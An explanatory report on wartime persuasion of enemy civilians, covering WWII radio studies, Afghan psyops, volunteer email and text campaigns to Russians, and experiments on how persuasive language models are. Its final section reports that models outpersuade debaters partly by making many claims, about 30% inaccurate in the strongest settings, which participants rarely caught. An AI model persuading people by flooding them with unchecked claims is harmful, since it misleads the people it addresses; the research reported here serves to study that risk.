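Four of the experts thought Iran's government was probably responsible, while the fifth thought Israel more likely. One caller's mother said her phone had not rung, which suggests the calls were diverted inside the phone network. Iran's government oversees that network, so it is the more likely culprit, though a hacker could also have diverted the calls. In either case, the people who heard the voices were in countries such as Britain and the United States, so this was not a conversation with civilians in enemy territory.

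Israel has developed one technology that an automated caller would need, a language model that understands spoken Arabic. Unit 8200, its electronic surveillance agency, trained the model on intercepted Palestinian calls and texts, according to a *Guardian* investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The reported purpose is surveillance, and the model's ability to understand speech is not evidence that the military uses it to talk to people.

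None of these cases shows a language model conversing with enemy civilians on behalf of a party to a war. This may have happened unnoticed, since people chatting on WhatsApp or Telegram can't easily tell whether a machine is answering. Militaries have a reason to try it, because experiments show chatbots can change some people's opinions.

### What a reply can cost

People in Lebanon who write to Unit 504, even out of curiosity, risk serious criminal penalties. The 1955 boycott law forbids contact with Israelis, under penalty of three to ten years of forced labour, according to L'Orient Today. The penal code separately bans contact with the enemy. The New Arab's *Pressure is mounting on Lebanon to remove its law boycotting Israel* reports that courts have applied this ban to any contact that might benefit the enemy, even indirectly. A lawyer quoted in This Is Beirut's *Will Lebanon Repeal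 Its Law Criminalizing Contact With Israel?* described a reporter who faced a charge that could carry a life sentence.

*The Debate in Lebanon over Direct Talks with Israel* (Mizrahi and Liberman-Alemu, 2026) reports that Lebanon's leaders signed a framework agreement with Israel in June 2026 after direct talks, but had not pushed to change the law by August. Citizens who accepted the invitation in the "Peace Talks" texts therefore risked prison for talking with Israel, even though their government was already doing so.

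The sender can also expose the people who talk to it. The Israeli military published a call in which a man from Jabalya, in northern Gaza, said Hamas had taken people's car keys and identity papers to stop them leaving (the IDF's *Recorded Phone Call of Gaza Resident*). In March 2026 it released a call in which a resident of Beirut's southern suburbs asked an officer to get rid of Hezbollah and told him "I am with you", according to 961 Today (2026). A Channel 12 programme blurred the faces of Unit 504's officers and concealed their names. It also played a call in which a Gazan named Munir accused Hamas of controlling UN aid staff. Munir may not be his real name, but people who knew him might recognize his voice. Another man had told the unit that Hamas would "destroy" anyone who criticized it.

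Even a person who only passes on warnings may feel in danger. Shaheen stayed away from his wife and five children that day, partly because he feared his contact with Israeli intelligence had made him a target.

Israelis who work for Iran face prison. A court sentenced Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old from Beit Shemesh, to three years, Hidabroot reported. Recruits may also put their families at risk. One defendant gave his Iranian handler identifying details about himself and his relatives, according to a 2026 indictment that The Jerusalem Post described. In the "Agents" case, authorities questioned some relatives and other people who had known about the contact.

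According to Komandiry Provala, an anonymous Russian-language project, Russia made voluntary surrender a separate crime, with a sentence of up to ten years, six days after Ukraine opened its hotline. A soldier who gets to Ukrainian lines is beyond the reach of Russian courts until a prisoner exchange, but a civilian who answers an enemy message usually stays in the country that forbids it and has evidence of the exchange on their phone.

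## What leaflets and radio did to civilian behaviour in earlier wars

During the Second World War, Italy and Germany punished people for listening to enemy radio. In 1941 an Italian who tuned in to the BBC risked two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio, according to Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020), in *War of the Waves*. Germans risked prison for listening and death for passing on what they heard, according to Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*. Many people in both countries listened anyway. Economists have since estimated what the broadcasts led listeners to do, and these estimates are more reliable than anything available for the messages sent to people in Gaza, Lebanon or Iran.

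### Why effects are hard to measure

After the Second World War, staff of the US Strategic Bombing Survey studied how bombing had affected production and morale. Adena and colleagues quote their finding that illegal radio listening and disbelief in official propaganda rose steadily in Germany during the last two years of the war. The Survey's staff attributed much of the disbelief to the bombing. The Allies dropped more than three-quarters of their bombs in the final year, when Germany was also losing on the ground. The staff also studied morale in Japan, where American aircraft dropped leaflets in 1945 naming cities they might bomb next. As with the evacuation orders in Gaza, the effect of those leaflets is hard to separate from that of the bombing.

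Radio listeners also chose to listen. A German who tuned in to London probably already doubted the government, so anyone comparing listeners with non-listeners would mistake opinions that had led people to listen for an effect of the BBC's broadcasts.

Interviews don't solve the problem, because people who have lived through a war may say whatever is safest. In autumn 1943, soon after the Allies captured Sicily, social scientists working for them asked Sicilians which radio station was most credible. Radio Palermo, which the Allies ran, came first with 47%, and the BBC got 22%. In Afghanistan in 2008, a US Navy officer, Robert Bebber, used more than 200 interviews to find out what people in Khost province thought. He wore body armour and carried weapons, and he acknowledged that this might have skewed the answers. He also cited a Pashtun saying that one "no" is worth a thousand "yeses", since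 a "yes" leads to more questions. The American research organization RAND quotes him in its review of US psychological operations there.

### Hills and sunspots

Hills sometimes create nearly the same conditions as an experiment that randomly assigns which towns can hear a broadcast, because a ridge can block the signal to one village and leave the next with clear reception. If the two villages are otherwise alike, a difference in how people behave is probably due to the radio, and researchers can measure it without asking villagers whether they listened.

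Gagliarducci and colleagues used the sun. BBC signals on medium wave travelled up from Britain at night, bounced off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere, and came down in Italy. Sunspots change the ionosphere, so reception in any one town varied from month to month, and it varied differently in different towns. Neither the BBC nor the Italian resistance could control this. In simplified form, the calculation was:

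reprisals in a town that month = effect of the signal × signal strength + the town's usual level + that month's level across occupied Italy + weather + chance

The second term removes lasting differences between towns, such as mountains where fighters could hide. The third removes the effects of events that touched every town, such as an Allied advance. The remaining comparison shows whether a town saw more violence in months when its reception was better than usual.

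These methods estimate the effect of being able to hear a station, which is smaller than the effect on someone who listens. They can also underestimate the radio's effect when news spreads by word of mouth. If people in a town with good reception pass on what they hear to a town with poor reception, the difference between the two towns shrinks.

Leaflets are harder to study this way because militaries usually choose to drop them in places where something is already happening.

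### The BBC in Germany

Adena and colleagues counted acts of resistance in the records of the People's Court, where Nazi judges tried nearly 2,000 people for political crimes in 1943 and 1944. The charges ranged from defeatist remarks to plots to kill Hitler. The researchers estimated BBC reception in more than 900 towns from the terrain and each town's distance from the transmitters. To isolate the effect of bombing, they used wind, which made distant targets harder for Allied bombers to reach.

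Better radio reception changed what people believed, but radio alone hardly changed what they did. In the Bombing Survey's interviews, people in places with better reception were more likely to say that they had listened to London and that German government information was biased. An increase in reception of one standard deviation raised resistance by only 0.32%.

Radio had more effect when combined with bombing. On average, doubling the tonnage of bombs raised new resistance cases by 4.8%. The increase was 8.3% where BBC reception was best and close to zero where it was worst. Adena and colleagues think this was because the BBC told Germans they were losing, and the bombers overhead were evidence they could see for themselves.

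The main weakness is that court records contain only the resistance that the authorities discovered. Adena and colleagues found that accounting for arrests hardly changed the estimated effect of bombing. But some of the resistance attributed to radio may have been people passing on the news, since repeating a BBC report that Germany was losing could itself be a crime. The transmitters and most of the bomber bases were also in the same part of England, so towns with good reception tended to be easier to bomb, which makes the combined effect harder to interpret.

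The broadcasts and the bombs did not cause a mass uprising either. Historians have often taken this as proof that bombing failed to turn Germans against the regime. Adena and colleagues argue that it may be better evidence of the power of the Gestapo, the secret police. Both explanations can be true.

### The BBC in occupied Italy

The Italian results look much more impressive. Gagliarducci and colleagues studied 5,873 municipalities in the months around their liberation from German occupation. They had no direct record of resistance, so they counted violent reprisals by German and Italian fascist forces. The average municipality had about one reprisal every 20 months. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength raised this to about one every five months. A statistical method better suited to rare events gave a smaller but still large increase.

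That improvement in signal was probably bigger than most of the month-to-month changes in the study, so the effect of an ordinary good month would have been smaller. But the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, because when the researchers replaced the real signal with 1,000 false ones based on sunspots from later decades, almost none gave an effect as large.

After the news, the BBC also read out coded messages, such as "The hen laid an egg", which told resistance fighters about weapons drops, targets and Allied attacks. Several results suggest that this practical information mattered more than persuasion. Good reception had an immediate effect, but reception over the previous two or four months had none. Towns with better reception during the war did not vote differently in 1946. Fascist radio and the Allied stations in southern Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no observable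 effect.

If the BBC worked by directing partisan brigades, its effect should have been much larger where brigades operated, but it was only about 7% larger there, perhaps because the maps of brigade activity are crude. A more basic weakness is that resistance was measured by reprisals, and a stronger signal might have changed how the occupiers responded to resistance. This is less likely because Gagliarducci and colleagues found no clear effect on violence unrelated to the resistance, such as killings during a retreat.

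Relative to the average, better radio reception increased reprisals with civilian victims more than those with partisan victims. Partisans could hide after an attack, while people in the nearest village often could not.

### Afghanistan, 2001–2010

American forces in Afghanistan used leaflets, posters, radio, billboards and conversations with elders to spread their messages. In *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan*, Munoz (2012) judged how well nine of their themes had worked. The claims that foreign troops brought peace and progress, that American technology was far superior to the Taliban's, and that Afghans should take part in elections were effective until 2005 but had mixed results afterwards. Four other themes had mixed results throughout. The two ineffective themes were the war on terror as a justification for the American presence and rewards for the capture of Taliban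 and al-Qaeda leaders.

RAND attributes much of the decline to events outside the military's control. Afghans became disillusioned with a corrupt government that provided neither security nor services. Many feared that it could not protect them from the Taliban once foreign troops left, a fear borne out when the Taliban returned to power in 2021. An Afghan who believed an American leaflet could still have decided that helping the Americans was too dangerous.

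Munoz rates face-to-face contact, including meetings with councils of elders, as the biggest success. This is plausible, since elders could question an officer and see whether he kept his promises. But the ratings are one reviewer's judgement, based on interviews, military reports, press coverage and opinion polls. The military had not systematically tested how people reacted to particular leaflets or broadcasts, and there was no comparison group.

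### Backlash

The best evidence of backlash, in which a message turns people against its sender or its request, comes from Serbian public radio, which probably wasn't trying to persuade the people it affected. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied Croatian villages near Serbia, where the two countries had fought in the 1990s. The radio promoted Serbian nationalism to listeners at home, but its signal also crossed the border.

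DellaVigna and colleagues took a portable radio to the centre of each of 139 villages and judged whether they could hear a Serbian public station. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in 2007 than in comparable villages without it, a large difference given that their average share was about 7%. Villages with reception were also more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti. The researchers estimate that the radio changed the votes of 3–4% of the people exposed to it.

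Many Croats apparently tuned in to Serbian radio for the music and heard the politics as well. In a laboratory experiment with 80 Croatian students, those who heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian stations. Hostility rose more among those who heard the nationalist public stations than among those who heard a more neutral private one, which suggests that the content mattered. Hungarian radio, which few Croats could understand, had no effect on voting.

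The main weakness is that only 16 of the 139 villages had reception. The researchers also measured reception two or three years after the election, although the transmitters had not changed. They found a similar effect in 2011 but only limited evidence of one in 2003. All of this happened in peacetime, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how people would react to a hostile broadcast while the two countries were at war.

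Americans caused offence in Afghanistan while trying to be respectful. They dropped leaflets with verses from the Koran calling for peace, but many Afghans considered it blasphemous to let holy verses fall in the dirt. They also dropped footballs with the flags of friendly countries. One was the Saudi flag, which carries the Islamic declaration of faith, so children playing with the balls were kicking holy words. Nobody measured whether the offence led anyone to help the Taliban.

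Foreign broadcasts can strengthen the government of the people who receive them. Kern and Hainmueller, cited by Gagliarducci and colleagues, found that West German television increased support for East Germany's government, mostly because it was entertaining.

### What separates success from failure

Persuasion seems to work better when people trust the source, when they can safely do what it asks, and when the sender is winning. The table compares these three conditions across the four cases in which civilians were among the listeners.

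| Messages | Did people trust the source? | Could they act safely? | Was the sender winning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC to Germany, 1943–44 | Many did | No | Yes | Slightly more resistance, mainly in combination with bombing |
| BBC to Italy, 1943–45 | Many did | No, but partisans had already accepted the danger | Yes | Probably more resistance at once, with no lasting change in opinion |
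| US military to Afghans, 2001–10 | Less as time passed | Often not | Less clearly after 2005 | Three of nine themes worked, and only until 2005 |
| Serbian radio heard in Croatia, 2007 | Probably not | Yes, by secret ballot | The war was over | Backlash |

Winning civilians' trust achieved little by itself. The BBC earned trust partly by admitting British defeats, and historians generally agree that Italians considered it reliable, but it seems to have won few lasting converts in Italy. The Afghan review can't be used to measure how much trust matters, because credibility was one of Munoz's criteria for judging a message effective. The German results suggest that trust helps most when people can check what they hear.

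There is better evidence that people's response depends on what they are asked to do. In Afghanistan, rewards for handing in weapons had mixed results, while rewards for betraying Taliban leaders, which could get an informer killed, did not work. Voting in a secret ballot is a much safer way to respond to a broadcast. Gagliarducci and colleagues cite Garcia-Arenas's finding that American radio increased support for Boris Yeltsin in Russia's 1991 presidential election.

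Italy is the obvious exception, since joining the resistance was extremely dangerous. But the partisans had already decided to fight, so the BBC only had to tell them when and where, which is much easier than persuading frightened civilians to take up arms.

In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) studied broadcasts urging fighters to defect from the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa that abducted many of its members. They compared areas that could hear the broadcasts with areas where hills blocked the signal, and found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. Escape was dangerous, but so was staying, and a fighter could do everything the message asked by escaping, whereas a civilian told to overthrow the government can't do it alone.

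This success had a drawback, since the group looted more as it lost fighters, according to a working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio*. The results also depended on the local economy. A summary by the American Economic Association reports that higher cotton prices made the broadcasts more effective and higher peanut prices made them less so, and that the researchers could not work out exactly why.

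Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that propaganda works better when the sender is winning. In Italy, the BBC's effect was about two-thirds larger in the months around a town's liberation, and American messages in Afghanistan became less effective as the Taliban recovered. But fighting was also heavier around liberation, which made coded instructions more useful, and Afghans had other reasons to lose faith. A proper test would also need a sender that was losing, and both studies of the BBC cover a period when the Allies were winning.

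### From radio to phones

The BBC did its best work in Italy by giving people who already wanted to act a time and a place. Phones are well suited to this, but there must be an organized group to coordinate. The fake accounts that urged people in Tehran to free the inmates of Evin Prison gave a time and a place, but they were addressing strangers rather than an organized group.

Trust will probably be harder to gain by phone. By late 1943 the BBC was broadcasting to Italy for more than four hours a day, so listeners could compare its reports with events over months or years. Someone who gets a text from an unknown number has almost nothing to judge it by. A sender can build a record through repeated warnings, as the Israeli military did in Gaza, but false alarms and faulty maps become part of that record too.

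A phone message also reaches people who would never have tuned in to an enemy station, so the sender has a wider audience but may anger more people. The Croatian results are a warning of this risk, though Croats could hear Serbian radio every day, while someone can delete a text in seconds. The effects of months of broadcasting are therefore a poor guide to how large an effect, good or bad, one text would have. A text also leaves evidence on the phone until its owner deletes it, whereas a German who had listened to London could hide this by turning the dial back.

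Researchers could compare places that happen to have phone coverage with places that don't, as they did with radio, but the effect of the enemy's texts would be harder to isolate, because a town with no signal also misses calls from relatives, local news and its own government's warnings. Senders can measure the effect better by varying the message between recipients and recording who responds, and a trial of emails to Russians has already measured responses. Militaries have been slow to measure results even with simpler tools. RAND recommended in 2012 that the US military test its messages with local focus groups and opinion surveys, and three years later Munoz and Dick (2015), in *Information Operations*, were still urging the Pentagon to establish measures of effectiveness.

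## Messages to Russian citizens and the field trial that measured them

Within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, volunteers in many countries began writing to Russian civilians about the war. According to *Bypassing Digital Iron Curtain, Activists Message Millions in Russia* (Dibble, 2022), Russia had blocked most social media and criminalized war reporting, but texts, WhatsApp and email still worked. Most of the volunteers seem to have lived outside the countries at war, and private people ran the campaigns, so these were influence operations rather than psychological operations. One campaign later joined researchers in a randomized trial that measured how recipients responded.

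### Texts to strangers

Squad303, a group that began as Polish friends working in cybersecurity and communications, launched the website 1920.in in early March 2022. The group had obtained about 20 million mobile numbers and nearly 140 million email addresses belonging to Russian people and companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Polskie Radio's *Polish programmers help break Putin’s censorship over Ukraine war*. Dibble describes the phone database as stolen. There were almost as many email addresses as people in Russia, so many were probably old or duplicates.

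The site gave each visitor a random phone number and a suggested text in Russian, which the visitor then sent. One text, quoted by LADbible, began "Hello, we do not know each other" and asked what Russian television was saying about the war. It sounded like a personal note, although the organizers supplied the words and software picked the recipient. For emails, Squad303 suggested an open letter against the war that it said 7,000 scientists had signed. A letter from Russian scientists may have been more credible than a stranger's opinion.

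Squad303 claimed 2 million messages in the first 48 hours and, according to LADbible, more than 7 million texts after a week. It claimed 30 million messages by 16 March and more than 40 million by 1 April. On these figures, volunteers sent about a million messages a day in the first week, more than 4 million a day over the next five days, and well under a million a day after that. The daily rate jumped as press coverage brought many new users to the site. The increase may also reflect a change in what the group counted, because the later totals include emails and WhatsApp messages.

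All these totals come from the organizers. The site could count how often it gave out a phone number, but it probably could not detect whether the visitor then sent the text or whether the text arrived.

Some texts did not arrive intact. In The Record's *We are unstoppable*, a masked representative of Squad303 said that Russian networks had started filtering the site's suggested texts, so that recipients saw only a hash sign. The group rewrote all the texts and planned to change the wording about every six hours, which it estimated was how long the filter took to catch up. The representative considered the filtering proof of success. It suggests that the Russian authorities had noticed the campaign, but they could have blocked the texts without knowing whether the messages persuaded anyone.

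Replies are slightly better evidence, though only anecdotes are available. Kathy, a teacher in San Francisco, told Dibble she had sent 95 or 96 messages and heard back from about 12 people. Anis Jerbi, a 19-year-old artist in Tunisia, had sent more than a hundred and received one reply, from someone who called him a liar and the war a "lawful, heroic act". Forty million messages would draw about 5 million replies at Kathy's rate and fewer than 400,000 at Jerbi's. Even a reliable reply rate would be weak evidence of persuasion, because some people wrote back to disagree, including a woman who told Kathy she was sorry that Kathy believed such information.

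Other volunteers posted news of the war in online reviews and travel forums. On 2 March 2022 Tripadvisor's chief executive recommended the site's Russia and Ukraine forums for sharing information, according to *Reviewing War* (2023), and the forums became a place to discuss the war. Unlike the texts and emails, which arrived uninvited, these posts could reach only people who went to the forums.

### Mail2Ru

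Fabian Falch, a Norwegian who runs a computer networking firm, built a similar system for email. When volunteers clicked a link on his site, Mail2Ru, an email opened in their own account with a message and a batch of Russian addresses filled in. Small batches from real people were more likely to get past spam filters than one enormous mailing. The emails also explained how to get around Russia's blocks on news sites.

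Two accounts give different totals. Julia Minson, a Harvard behavioural scientist who worked with Falch, wrote in Time that Falch estimated about 50 million messages from 500,000 volunteers, with 100 addresses in each email. A Harvard Kennedy School profile gives more than 60 million messages, 550,000 volunteers and a limit of 150 addresses. The larger figures may be more recent.

In both accounts, the average is 100 to 110 addresses per volunteer, or about one email each. Mail2Ru may therefore have calculated one of its figures from the other, for example by counting clicks and multiplying by 100. Like Squad303's totals, these count messages that volunteers were supposed to have sent, not messages that Russians read.

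Minson, who was born in Russia and has Ukrainian roots, liked the project but worried that its first emails would put readers off. "It's very easy to get into shame-blame," Falch said of those emails. Minson expected Russians who wanted to think well of their country to resent an uninvited email accusing its troops of killing innocents.

She studies what she calls conversational receptiveness, which means choosing words that show a willingness to engage with the other person's view. Receptive writers use phrases such as "I understand that" and soften their claims with words like "sometimes" or "possibly". Her team halved the length of the emails, removed the blame and focused on the war's human and economic toll. They also wrote more versions, partly because varied wording is harder to filter. In 2022 students in her lab were already looking into using AI to make messages more receptive without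 editing each one by hand.

Some evidence for this approach came from another war. Minson wrote that people who say they are interested in the other side's view make a better impression and argue more effectively, and that this worked even when Israelis read messages from Palestinians during the fighting in Gaza in spring 2021.

Minson also wanted the emails to start conversations. She compared the original ones to leaflets dropped on German cities in the Second World War, which nobody could answer. But Mail2Ru did not track replies, because a record of them could have exposed the people who wrote back. As a result, the organizers could not tell whether the new wording worked.

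### The trial

Minson, Erlich and colleagues tested the wording with Mail2Ru's help in *Countering Authoritarian Censorship via Grassroots Communication Campaigns* (2026). They invited behavioural scientists to write emails encouraging Russians to watch an uncensored video about the invasion, then randomly assigned about 260,000 recipients to one of eleven expert-designed messages or one of two control conditions.

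Random assignment gave the researchers the comparison groups that studies of evacuation orders lack. Opponents of the war were about equally common in every group, so if one group engaged with the video much more than another, the email was probably the reason.

Most of the expert designs did no better than the controls, but the best one nearly doubled engagement with the video. The best message worked again in a second trial six months later.

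The repeat matters because luck probably helps whichever of eleven messages does best. If eleven people each toss identical coins 20 times, one will probably get noticeably more heads than the rest, but that person would not be expected to do better than the others in a second round. The winning email did well again, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

A third study, which looked for the reasons behind these results, found initial evidence that respectful engagement with opposing views might work best under censorship and repression. This fits Minson's earlier advice and the Croatian radio study, in which nationalist broadcasts made listeners more hostile. It is still the least certain of the findings, and the researchers word it cautiously. Bias is also possible, because Minson had been recommending receptive language since 2022 and Falch, whose campaign was being tested,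 is a co-author. The two field trials are harder to bias because the researchers registered their plans in advance and counted what recipients did.

### What a doubling is worth

The abstract gives the size of the improvement relative to the controls but omits the absolute rates, meaning the percentages of recipients who opened the email, clicked or watched. Without them nobody can work out how many extra viewers the best message produced. The calculation itself is simple:

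extra viewers = emails sent × share who watch after a control email × (ratio − 1)

A ratio of 2 means that viewing doubled. The trial's best message nearly doubled viewing, so the increase was slightly smaller than the control group's viewing rate. If the researchers split the 260,000 recipients evenly, each of the 13 groups had 20,000 people. The table shows the effect of an exact doubling on a group of that size at three hypothetical control rates, none of which is an estimate of the real one.

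| Invented control rate | Viewers, control email | Viewers, best email | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 40 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% | 200 | 400 | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 percentage points |

At the lowest of these rates, only 40 of every 20,000 people who received the best email would watch. But a campaign the size of Mail2Ru could still find a large audience. Sixty million control emails would bring 60,000 viewers, and sixty million of the best email would bring 120,000. Minson and colleagues also conclude that, at scale, even poorly designed messages can engage large audiences.

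Sending the control email to twice as many people would produce as many responses as doubling the response rate. For volunteers, though, rewriting the email takes less work than finding another 60 million addresses, and it annoys fewer people.

The trial measures three steps between sending an email and the recipient acting on it as one: reaching the recipient, being read and getting a first response. The winning email may have had a better subject line or a more convincing argument. It may also have got past more spam filters, in which case part of its advantage had nothing to do with persuasion.

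Some of the other designs that failed may still have helped a little. With 20,000 people in a group and a control rate of 1%, an increase from 200 viewers to 220 would be indistinguishable from chance. The result does show that experts could not reliably write a message that made a large difference, so anyone planning such a campaign has good reason to test several versions first.

The controls were probably plain emails with a link to the same video. If so, the doubling measures the benefit of better wording. Measuring the benefit of writing to people at all would require a comparison with Russians who received no email.

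### From watching to believing

Minson and colleagues' field trial measured engagement with the video. The results do not show whether viewers changed their minds, told anyone about the video or did anything against the war, and some viewers may already have opposed the war.

Another experiment, reported in *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024), did measure belief. In November 2022, it tested fact-checks of pro-invasion claims in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Estonia and Kazakhstan. Each participant saw zero to three fact-checks, chosen at random, and then said whether they believed the claims. In Russia, the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, but across the five countries they did not change which side people supported.

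Russian-language organizations working in each country wrote the fact-checks, so these were not strictly foreign messages. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, whereas someone who gets an email from a stranger can delete it unread. If people who read a correction carefully still support the same side, a link in an email probably won't change their position either. This is not especially surprising, since a person can accept that one story was false and still want their own country to win.

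A survey by the Open Mind Institute, which campaigns against propaganda, had a similar result. It tested several narratives about the war on a representative group of Russians. WEI's *The angry, the sad, and the terrified* reports that some issues could stir anger or fear, but that people were reluctant to change their stance. The institute hopes to get Russians to act in favour of peace, so it had no obvious reason to understate any change in their views.

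The Russian government's own messages had a far larger effect in a survey experiment a year before the invasion. In *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin’s propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion*, Krishnarajan and Tolstrup (2023) showed Russians descriptions of threats like those state media later used, together with statements from Putin. Support for military aggression against neighbouring countries rose from around 8% to 48%, and to as much as 59% among Putin's supporters.

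Those 40 percentage points are a poor guide to what a foreign sender could achieve. The messages quoted the participants' own president, and agreeing with him was safe. The war was also still hypothetical at the time, whereas by November 2022 Russians had been hearing the government's case for it for nine months. But the experiment does show that a message could greatly change Russians' views on war, at least in a survey. The weak results of the fact-checks may have more to do with their timing and source than with a general resistance to persuasion.

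### From believing to acting

Even a Russian whom the video convinced would have had good reasons to keep quiet. Chapkovski and Zakharov (2022) report in *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war* that the state has threatened opponents of the war with enormous fines and up to 15 years in prison. They point out that these threats also make it hard to establish how many Russians oppose the war. As in earlier wars, survey participants may give the safe answer. Counts of video views mostly avoid this problem.

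Fear also limits how far a message can spread by word of mouth, because a viewer who is afraid to mention an email won't multiply its effect by telling friends. Meduza's *A hostile world* (2026) describes people who avoid others because they could lose their freedom over an innocent conversation about peace. Some supporters of the war also complain of isolation and fear.

It has also become harder to reach Russians. By March 2026 the authorities were throttling WhatsApp and Telegram and had already blocked YouTube, according to The Moscow Times' *Resisting the Kremlin's Communication Crackdown Requires New Thinking* (2026). An email may still arrive, but a reader who needs special software to watch the video has one more reason to give up.

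Cutting people off completely would harm the Russian government, as it did Iran's. It would damage the economy, and FREE Policy Briefs (2026) cites research arguing that a government that restricts communication too much loses information it needs to govern.

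## How persuasive language models are and what personalization adds

The behavioural scientists who wrote emails to Russians had to guess what their readers would object to, whereas a language model can answer an objection within seconds. In recent experiments, the best models have changed people's political opinions more than campaign advertisements and champion debaters did. But almost all the participants were paid, most lived in countries at peace, and the researchers did not present the model as speaking for an enemy.

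### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to groups. One group chats with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The control group chats with a model about something unrelated, or does nothing. Everyone rates the statement again afterward.

persuasive effect = average final rating in the persuaded group − average final rating in the control group

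Suppose both groups start at 45, the persuaded group ends at 57 and the control group ends at 47. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the control group, which heard no argument, also rose by 2 points.

A 10-point effect on a rating scale is an average, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. Some studies instead measure the percentage of people who support a policy, and changes in that percentage are not comparable with points on a rating scale.

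### Persuading with facts, true and false

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), later published in *Science*. It had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political positions and lasted nine minutes on average.

The most persuasive model was a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.8 points. An August 2024 version, thought to be the same size, moved it by 8.6. The difference seems to come from the later stage of training, when a company shapes how a model responds. Size mattered less, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model adding about 1.6 points.

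Most documented wartime messages are one-way, so the results for written messages are especially relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and that a conversation moved people 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. In both cases the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, although these readers had agreed to read it.

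The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values and "deep canvassing", a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic conversation, were both less effective than the plain instruction.

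The models' claims were often inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

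Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested models on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by around 10 points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Support for a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics. PsyPost also reported that the models were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence.

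People seem easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. Few Americans in 2024 were still undecided about Donald Trump, and people under bombardment are likely to have equally settled views of whoever is bombing them. Accuracy was also a problem, and Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models' factual claims were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions.

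Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this instruction with American participants. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and made little difference on average across four models. A sender would therefore have to test the instruction on its own model.

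### Models against human persuaders

Armies already employ people to talk to enemy civilians, so a model would have to offer some advantage over them. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (a standardized difference of 0.02). But results varied widely between studies, several studies used the old GPT-3 family of models, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

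*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Three of the researchers tested newer models in August 2025 and found them more persuasive than a video. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

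Human persuaders had a better chance in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In 18,978 conversations, the study tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several kinds of people, among them 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

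The models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. After the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could have been due to chance.

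The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to a similar reply length and speed. An ordinary model reply had 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, so a model that made many of them lost little credibility.

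This is a serious limitation for persuasion by ordinary text message. A single text in Arabic or Persian holds 70 characters, and even several joined together can't fit 37 claims. A model would keep more of its advantage on WhatsApp or Telegram if people stayed to read its replies.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most wartime messages ask people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

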